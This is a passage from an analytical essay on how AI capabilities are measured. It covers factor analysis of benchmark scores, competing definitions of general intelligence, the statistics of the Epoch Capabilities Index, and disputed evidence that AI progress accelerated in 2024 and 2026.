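A *loading* measures how strongly a task depends on an ability, and *w* measures how strongly the ability depends on model size. The error term accounts for the quirks of a particular task, such as a confusing answer format, so that they don't count as ability. Kearns estimated all these quantities together from the models' scores and sizes.

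The scores first need adjusting, because guessing earns points and because the last few percentage points are usually the hardest to gain. If *c* is the score a model would get by guessing, the adjusted score is, apart from scaling constants,

log[(score − *c*) / (1 − score)]

On a yes-or-no task, *c* is 0.5. A score of 75% becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0, and a score of 95% becomes log(0.45/0.05) ≈ 2.2.

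Kearns applied the method to 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. A simpler analysis, with no adjustment and no term for size, attributed 72% of the variation that the tasks shared to one ability, which Kearns thinks is largely a proxy for size. The structured model attributed 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation to three separate abilities. However, a version with adjusted scores but no term for size gave almost the same division, so the adjustment seems to explain most of the difference from the simpler analysis.

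To test the structured model on unseen tasks, Kearns left out one kind of task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to estimate how it related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20% from that relation. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from size alone, and the structured model's predictions were better on all 19 tasks. This is good evidence that the estimated abilities contain information that size does not.

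The evidence that the structured model beats the best existing method is much weaker. That method, which treats all variation in the scores as ability, had an average error of 1.473. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, which would happen by luck about 18% of the time if the methods were equally good. Kearns also tested the difference and found that it was not statistically significant. About 70% of the gap in average error comes from a single task.

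The method also doesn't settle what the abilities are. Kearns interpreted each ability by looking at which tasks had high loadings on it. These were counting and simple parsing for one ability, sarcasm and causal judgement for another, and problems that take several steps for a third. Someone else might interpret the same loadings differently. Every task was also multiple choice, so the data can't separate reasoning from skill at multiple-choice questions.

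### Whether a useful score needs a theory

Freiesleben argues that before researchers write any test questions, they should map the constructs, or abilities, they want to measure and how these relate. They could start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number series, under broad abilities, such as reasoning, and describes how the broad abilities relate. They would build a test for each narrow reasoning task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether it correlates with scores for memory and other abilities as the theory predicts. Users will draw conclusions from the word "reasoning" anyway, and researchers can use the network to state those conclusions as predictions and test them. This approach is also more practical for AI than for human psychology, because a model can take hundreds of tests, which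 few people would agree to do.

When results don't match the network's predictions, either the test or the network may be wrong, and the data don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. But if researchers can revise the network after every failure, they can make it fit any result, so they should commit to their predictions in advance. For example, under the human theory, reasoning and knowledge should correlate anyway, so the result from Desai and colleagues counts against it only if someone has already said how strong the correlation should be.

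If a benchmark score predicts what users need to know, it may not matter which ability it measures. Wedgwood's shrinking pieces of clay helped to control kilns without a theory of heat. Zhu's results give this view some support. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitated professional work or tasks for agents. When Zhu left out one of these four, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the differences between models on it. Estimating several abilities raised that to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Zhu predicted benchmark scores rather than performance in actual work, but did not have to decide what any benchmark measures.

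The practical reply is right for someone choosing between this month's models. It is less convincing for models unlike those already tested, because a correlation can stop holding without warning. If a company trains its next model on questions like those in a benchmark, the score may rise without any improvement in the things it used to predict. A buyer who knows why the score predicted those things has some chance of noticing. A government that wants to rule out a dangerous ability in a new kind of model needs more evidence than a correlation among older models.

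### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks take their questions from exams written for people. These exams have a long record of validation, but their validity depends partly on the test-takers being human. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American high school math contest that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who does well can almost certainly handle longer numbers with more time and paper. Language models had particular trouble with longer numbers, so a good AIME score didn't show that they could do the same.

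Contamination is also a much smaller problem with human test takers. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in their own testing, and that the population of models changes much faster than any human population, so an average or a correlation can soon be out of date. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but according to Kearns, they could not get an acceptable fit.

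Models may also reach the same answers as people by a different method. Freiesleben cites research by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that language models use trigonometry to add numbers. Pocket calculators don't add as people do either, so this is no reason to deny that models can add. But a different method may fail on different questions. Studies up to 2025 found, for example, that changing the names in an arithmetic problem could change models' scores drastically, though few people would find the new version harder.

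Kearns concludes that theories of human ability can't be applied to language models without distortion, while Freiesleben would start from those theories and revise them where they fail. Both positions require new evidence from models. An exam written for people, such as a medical licensing exam, can still show how many of its questions a model gets right, but it takes a separate test to find out whether a model that passes can also tell when a patient has misunderstood a question.

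## Whether there is one general ability

A medical exam and the claim about graduate physics each concern a particular subject. Companies and governments also want to know how capable a system is in general, and "general" is the hardest part of that question to define. A general score is an average over many kinds of task, and no natural fact determines how much weight each kind should get.

Suppose two systems take tests of mathematics, writing and office work:

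| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 |
| Writing | 60 | 70 |
| Office work | 30 | 70 |
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 63 |
| Average, mathematics 60%, the others 20% each | 72 | 58 |
| Average, office work 60%, the others 20% each | 48 | 66 |

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and calculus, and each system scores the same on all three as it did on mathematics as a whole, mathematics becomes three of the five tests, or 60% of the total, and A wins. The order is the same under any weights only when one system does at least as well as the other on every test.

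A tester could weight each task by what employers pay for it. OpenAI's charter also uses an economic standard when it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the range of a human mind, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But weights based on pay would shift as AI changes wages. If a system translates documents for almost nothing, translators' share of all wages will fall, and the system's score may fall too, although the system hasn't changed.

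### Counting every problem equally

Another idea is to count every possible problem equally. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* for programs that search for the best of many options. It shows that all such programs do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided they never check the same option twice.

Prediction is similar. Suppose a program is given the first three digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s and must predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences, and each three-digit beginning can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any rule is right for exactly 8 of the 16. A program that predicts that patterns will continue therefore does no better than one that predicts they will break.

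Equal weights describe a world in which patterns are no more likely to continue than to break. In our world they usually continue, so a program that relies on this has a large advantage. The theorem rules out a method that is best under every weighting, but not a system that is good at nearly everything people care about.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that no AI can be good at every computable task. It adds that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many tasks. This second argument assumes that tasks have little in common, but someone who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for contracts and cookbooks.

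### Definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also included every problem a computer can simulate, but gave simpler ones more weight. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game in which the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, at most 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024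 and a 100-bit one about 1 in 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that mostly repeats whatever has worked best so far scores higher.

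No program can calculate *K* exactly for every environment, so in practice the score can only be approximate. The weights also fall so fast with complexity that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, even though nearly all environments are more complex (*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, 2019).

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which the theory calls the *reference machine*. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes, but ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. On such a machine, a very short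 program describes an environment that permanently cuts off all reward once an agent departs from that agent's behaviour. Similarly, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on one machine, can score close to the lowest on another.

Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that programs have short translations into some standard language, but then someone would have to choose that language. Someone therefore still has to choose the formula's weights, although the choice now looks like a technical detail.

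In 2019 François Chollet, later a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed measuring learning instead of performance. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, a program that reaches a certain standard at chess after 100 games is more intelligent than one that needs 10 million, unless its makers programmed it with chess openings. The definition separates intelligence from stored knowledge, but someone still has to choose the scope of tasks. It also doesn't measure how much a system can do. Legg and Hutter note that a young child may learn faster than an adult but can do much less.

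Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems separately on performance and breadth. On their scale, a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system reaches at least the 99th. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. A system is general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, but whether it does depends on how one counts the tasks.

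*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten domains based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities and explicitly weights each at 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
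| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model is current, but the table shows which conclusions depend on the weights. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no weights could put it behind. Its total of 57% does depend on them, and would rise to 63% if vision, hearing and speed were left out. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have got zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the testers also choose the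 system's memory conditions. A harness that saves notes between sessions might raise the storage score above zero.

The total also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that disproves a conjecture of Erdős can't score any higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues set this limit deliberately, because they wanted to compare AI with one educated person rather than with all experts combined, but it makes the score a poor measure of what AI can do.

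### The evidence for a general factor

The choice of weights would matter less if systems that were good at one thing were good at everything, because most averages would then rank them in much the same order. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, which he attributed to a general factor, *g*.

*Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. With a single factor, the model is

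test score = loading × *g* + a part specific to the test

If the scores and *g* are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, then checks whether another factor is needed to explain what remains.

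Early studies of language models found strong correlations between scores on different tests but differed on the number of factors behind them. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, and Kearns reports that their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. That factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced a table of scores to a few dimensions and used these to predict performance on other tasks, including work as agents.

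More recent studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that this factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it accounted for 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. In a wider comparison, the same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard knowledge test, though that correlation may be based on only a handful of models. The results also depend on which models an analyst includes and on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

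Zhu applied two kinds of test to the July 2026 leaderboard and got conflicting results. The structural test checked whether the four benchmarks that imitate professional work need a factor of their own. The largest factor accounted for 9.5 of the 12 units of variation, where one unit is the variation of a single benchmark. The next accounted for only 0.9, less than the 1.6 that random numbers can produce in a table of that size. That left one factor, and the result held after Zhu removed the effect of release date. In the predictive test, however, estimating several abilities gave slightly better predictions than taking a simple average, and this was true for most of the academic benchmarks as well.

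Both results can be right, because a second factor has to be large to stand out from noise among 96 combinations of model and setting, whereas a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The models probably differ mainly in one respect and slightly in several others that can't be identified from the data. Neither result shows that professional work requires a separate ability, because when Zhu predicted one professional benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors.

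Even a very strong common factor need not be a cause inside the models. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many unrelated abilities can produce the same pattern. If there are 1,000 independent skills, each of which a model has or lacks by chance, and each test draws on a random 790 of them, any two tests will share about 624 skills. Their scores will then correlate at about 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, without any general ability. Scores could also correlate because companies tend to improve many things at once, and a new model usually has better data and longer training in several subjects.

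A composite can still be useful. Lewis gives the example of football, where ability is a mixture of speed, vision, ball control and other things that depend on the situation, but Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, can rank models in the same way even if no single ability underlies it.

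### Uneven abilities and the human reference

AI abilities can be very uneven even when test scores are strongly correlated, because correlations show only whether models that do better on one test also do better on another. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that is very rare in people. If three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in memory, the correlation is perfect even though all three do badly in memory. A test on which every model scores zero has no correlation with anything, so it drops out of the analysis. Factor analysis could therefore find a strong general factor among models that all have the same serious weakness.

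Whether a profile is uneven depends on what it is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues set the top of each scale at the level of an educated adult, which gives such a person an even profile by definition. Goldfeder and colleagues object that people are specialised too. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Some animals navigate by echolocation. If the scales were based on the abilities of a chess program and a bat, people's profiles would look very uneven.

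That is a good argument against defining generality by the human profile, but the profile is still a practical reference. Most jobs, offices and exams were designed for people. An employer who gives a person's work to a machine needs to know which human abilities the machine lacks, and will care very little whether it has a bat's abilities.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the same issue in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general, and he offered chess as evidence, because human brains don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from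 artificial general intelligence* reported that LeCun made a related point in India two months later, that people can only imagine problems they can understand.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers), so in theory they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747, even if people play chess imperfectly.

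Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors answered in 2026 that even if this is true in theory, a brain with limited time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also do useful things they can't.

Both sides claim too much. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop is a Turing machine too, so computability can't be what makes a mind general. Inventing chess and aeroplanes is much better evidence for Hassabis's view. On the other side, the fraction of possible problems that people can solve is tiny only if every problem counts equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern and no use. LeCun and colleagues themselves give some tasks more weight when they use the word "important" to define their alternative.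 Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks to count and what resources to allow, and no experiment could settle that.

### Rating tasks and systems on many scales

If nobody can agree on weights, one option is to report a separate score for each ability and let people with a particular task in mind choose the weights. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. The levels run from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. Each level has a written description and three examples. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might need level 4 in understanding other minds but level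 0 in working with numbers.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels the five agreed on. The ratings showed that some benchmarks test more than their makers intended. For example, a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

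A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would bring that score below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. A model's abilities across scales also help explain its failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

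Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor of success for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictors on the measure that Desai and colleagues used, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The success rates predicted from the ratings were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about four percentage points on new benchmarks.

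This is some of the best evidence that a description of what a system can do may help predict how it will do on untested tasks. A benchmark average can't do this for individual questions. It is weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities, because predictions from only six of the scales were about as good. It also doesn't establish how far apart the levels are. Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities as being on a ratio scale, which would make level 4 twice level 2. But their predictor was a random forest, a method that only checks whether each rating is above or below certain cut-offs. It would work about as well if the levels were spaced differently, so its success supports only the order of the levels.

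The scales have no upper limit, but the number of hard questions is limited. The best of the 15 models, including OpenAI's o1 from 2024, still answered a good share of the level 5 questions correctly. Researchers will have to write harder questions to measure the models of 2026 on these scales.

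## Putting models on one scale from many benchmarks

Eighteen scores per model may suit someone with a particular task in mind, but charting AI progress requires one number that keeps its meaning for years. No single benchmark provides this because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A test hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would have given nearly every model of 2022 a score close to zero. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale, using statistical methods long used in chess ratings and school exams.

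### Ratings from wins and losses

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength, which is a positive number. If two players have strengths *a* and *b*, then

chance that the first player wins = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A player with strength 2 beats a player with strength 1 two times in three, so the odds are 2 to 1. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. Strength is therefore on a ratio scale, though only as a measure of the odds of winning.

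Elo ratings, which chess players use, are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a player with rating *R*₁ beats one with rating *R*₂ is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400.

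These ratings suit games because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. But even in chess, the odds of winning can be a poor measure of skill. The best programs never lose to people, so by that measure they are infinitely better. As Lewis points out, the programs find moves that no person would, but they win mostly because people eventually make a clear mistake and programs don't. The gap between two ratings also depends on the game. The stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, so the same gap in skill could produce a larger gap in ratings in tennis.

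### From games to benchmarks

*Item response theory* treats each test question as an opponent. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that someone of ability *C* correctly answers a question of difficulty *D* is

1 / (1 + e^(*D* − *C*))

Apart from the unit, this is the Elo formula. Most versions add a slope, α, because some questions separate strong test takers from weak ones more sharply than others. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this version to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Its formula is

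score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, and *D* and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. For the same two scores on a benchmark with another slope, the gap is 3 divided by that slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a programming test, so the gap would be about 14 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 38 on WeirdML.

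A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. This works even for models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose model X took only benchmark 1 and scored 50%, model Z took only benchmark 2 and scored 50%, and model Y took both, scoring 88% and 27%. If both slopes are 1, Y is 2 units above the difficulty of benchmark 1 and 1 unit below that of benchmark 2. Benchmark 2 is therefore 3 units harder than benchmark 1, and Z is 3 units more capable than X.

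Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Under an earlier convention, GPT-5 scored 2.7. An arbitrary zero and unit are harmless in themselves, since Celsius has them too and its degrees are still equal.

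### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

Lewis's main objection is that ECI points have no such claim to be equal. The scores establish that one model did better than another on a benchmark, but the logistic curve determines how many units apart they are, and Epoch AI chose that curve because it is the usual one. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%. According to Lewis, it fitted the data about as well (the two curves accounted for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores). Yet the two curves can give very different sizes for the same improvement on one benchmark:

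| Improvement in score | Size on the logistic curve (slope 1) | Size on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| From 27% to 50% | 1.0 units | 23 points |
| From 50% to 88% | 2.0 units | 38 points |
| From 88% to 99% | 2.6 units | 11 points |

On the logistic curve, the last improvement is the biggest of the three. On the straight line it is the smallest.

In practice, the choice between these two curves matters less than it appears from the table. A model that scores 99% on one benchmark has usually also been tested on harder ones, where it gets mid-range scores, and the two curves are very similar in that range. Lewis accepts that another standard curve would change the details of the index but not its general shape.

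The more serious problem is that the method uses the same curve, shifted and stretched, for every benchmark. A rise from 27% to 50% always counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88% on the same test. Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are easy and half are at research level. Models' scores would climb quickly to 50%, stay there for a long time and then climb again. Fitting one S-shaped curve to these scores would misjudge how much the models improved while their scores stayed near 50%.

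The shared curve is also needed to separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, so that a small improvement raises the score a lot. Scores on the latest tests would keep rising at the same pace. A narrow benchmark has a steep slope, so the formula can detect this, but only if the curves have the same shape. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the same scores could come from either slow progress on narrow tests or fast progress on wide ones.

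This is a realistic worry because people design benchmarks around the models they want to test. A benchmark on which every current model scores 0% or 100% is of little use, so benchmark makers aim for questions that today's best models sometimes get right. Temperature scales avoid this problem because their reference points, such as the boiling point of water, don't change when thermometers improve.

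### Michell's objection, and a choice between two models

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for decades. Joel Michell argues that psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, assumes abilities are quantities with equal units instead of testing whether they are. IQ testers, for example, traditionally rank people by their total scores and then assign numbers so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers defined the scale that way.

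Michell also noticed that in item response theory, the intervals between abilities depend on people sometimes failing questions they usually get right. Suppose every question were perfect, so that everyone above a certain ability always got it right and everyone below always got it wrong. Someone who passed the ten easiest questions would be better than someone who passed only nine, but the answers wouldn't show by how much. The intervals therefore disappear as the questions become more precise, whereas degrees of temperature became better defined as thermometers improved.

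Lewis's partial answer is that a question people of a given ability answer correctly 70% of the time gives more information than one they always get right, so perfectly sharp questions may not measure ability better. But this works only if the inconsistency comes from ability itself. If it comes from ambiguous wording or faulty marking, the intervals partly measure those faults.

The Rasch model gives intervals a more consistent meaning by requiring every question to have the same slope. An extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question, just as an extra Elo point does against every opponent. On the ECI, ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so a point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds. Epoch AI could in theory restrict the index to benchmarks with equal slopes, but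 it would have to discard much of its data. The index would also still measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which need not rise in proportion to anything a user cares about.

Mokken scaling takes the opposite approach and assumes only that a more capable model does at least as well on every question. This assumption is much easier to believe, and it lets each benchmark have its own curve, but the method can only rank the models. Lewis complains that the ECI falls between these two methods and has the weaknesses of both.

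Schools have tried something similar to the ECI, joining tests for different ages into one scale to measure how much children learn each year. Depending on the method, the scale can stretch or shrink as children get older, and there is little evidence to show which version is right. Examiners often have data from hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI, by Lewis's count, has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

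### The case for the index

Epoch AI's case for its index is strongest on how it ranks models. The index can compare models that share no benchmark, and it gives more credit for doing well on hard tests without anyone deciding by hand which tests are hard. Companies sometimes publish only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, according to its *FAQ*. The logistic curve and the straight line give similar results, which also supports the ranking, because an order that holds under both doesn't depend on which one is used.

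Epoch AI says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 on the index should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index, and that companies can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

The claim that equal intervals mean equally impressive jumps did badly in an early check. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had been less impressed by the later jump. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases in between had made GPT-5 less surprising, or that the estimates for old models were unreliable because those models had few scores. Lewis thinks the sizes of these leads are simply a product of the assumptions. People's impressions are a poor standard of measurement, but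 it is hard to see what else could test a claim about impressiveness.

### Measuring whether progress has sped up

The dispute matters most for claims that AI is improving faster than before. Suppose a company's best model scores 130, then 140 a year later and 160 a year after that. The top score rose 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, so progress was twice as fast in the second year. The scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect this ratio. If someone doubles all the scores and adds 50, the gains become 20 and 40. But scores of 130, 145 and 160 would put the three models in the same order and show no acceleration, so a claim that progress was twice as fast requires an interval scale.

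Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. It found strong evidence of it in the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time), but no sign of it in an index based on WeirdML. For the first three, two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

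Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the analysis could not establish an exact growth rate. The three measures that sped up also focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and companies can train their models on the results. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, perhaps too little to reveal a change.

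In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a result based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. It used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, which also covers unreleased models. According to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR took this to mean that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at its earlier pace.

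A confidence interval like this accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about the scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

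The estimated speed-up also depends on when the faster period is taken to start. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a speed-up of 1.86 times if that period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's own analysis of that model, reports that most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, which made its score less certain. The choice of curve affects scores near the ceiling most, so the newest models are the hardest to place on the scale, and the claim of acceleration depends on them.

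METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German. The estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because the index has sometimes risen less than the models' real-world effects, and because some growth rates had recently increased again. Drawing also on interviews, staff surveys and internal data, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. However, METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders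 can't check how well that evidence supports the judgement.

### Did the models change in 2024, or the tests?

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster. It also noted that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Two measures that agree are usually better evidence than one, but Lewis has a rival explanation that would apply to both.

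Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which these models are best at. Suppose AI at first improves each year by one unit in knowledge and one in reasoning, and later by none in knowledge and two in reasoning. An index that counts both equally shows steady progress. If the index shifts to depend mostly on reasoning tests, progress seems to double. Lewis suspects that something like this happened to the ECI, and that the time horizon has a similar shift where its short tasks give way to longer ones.

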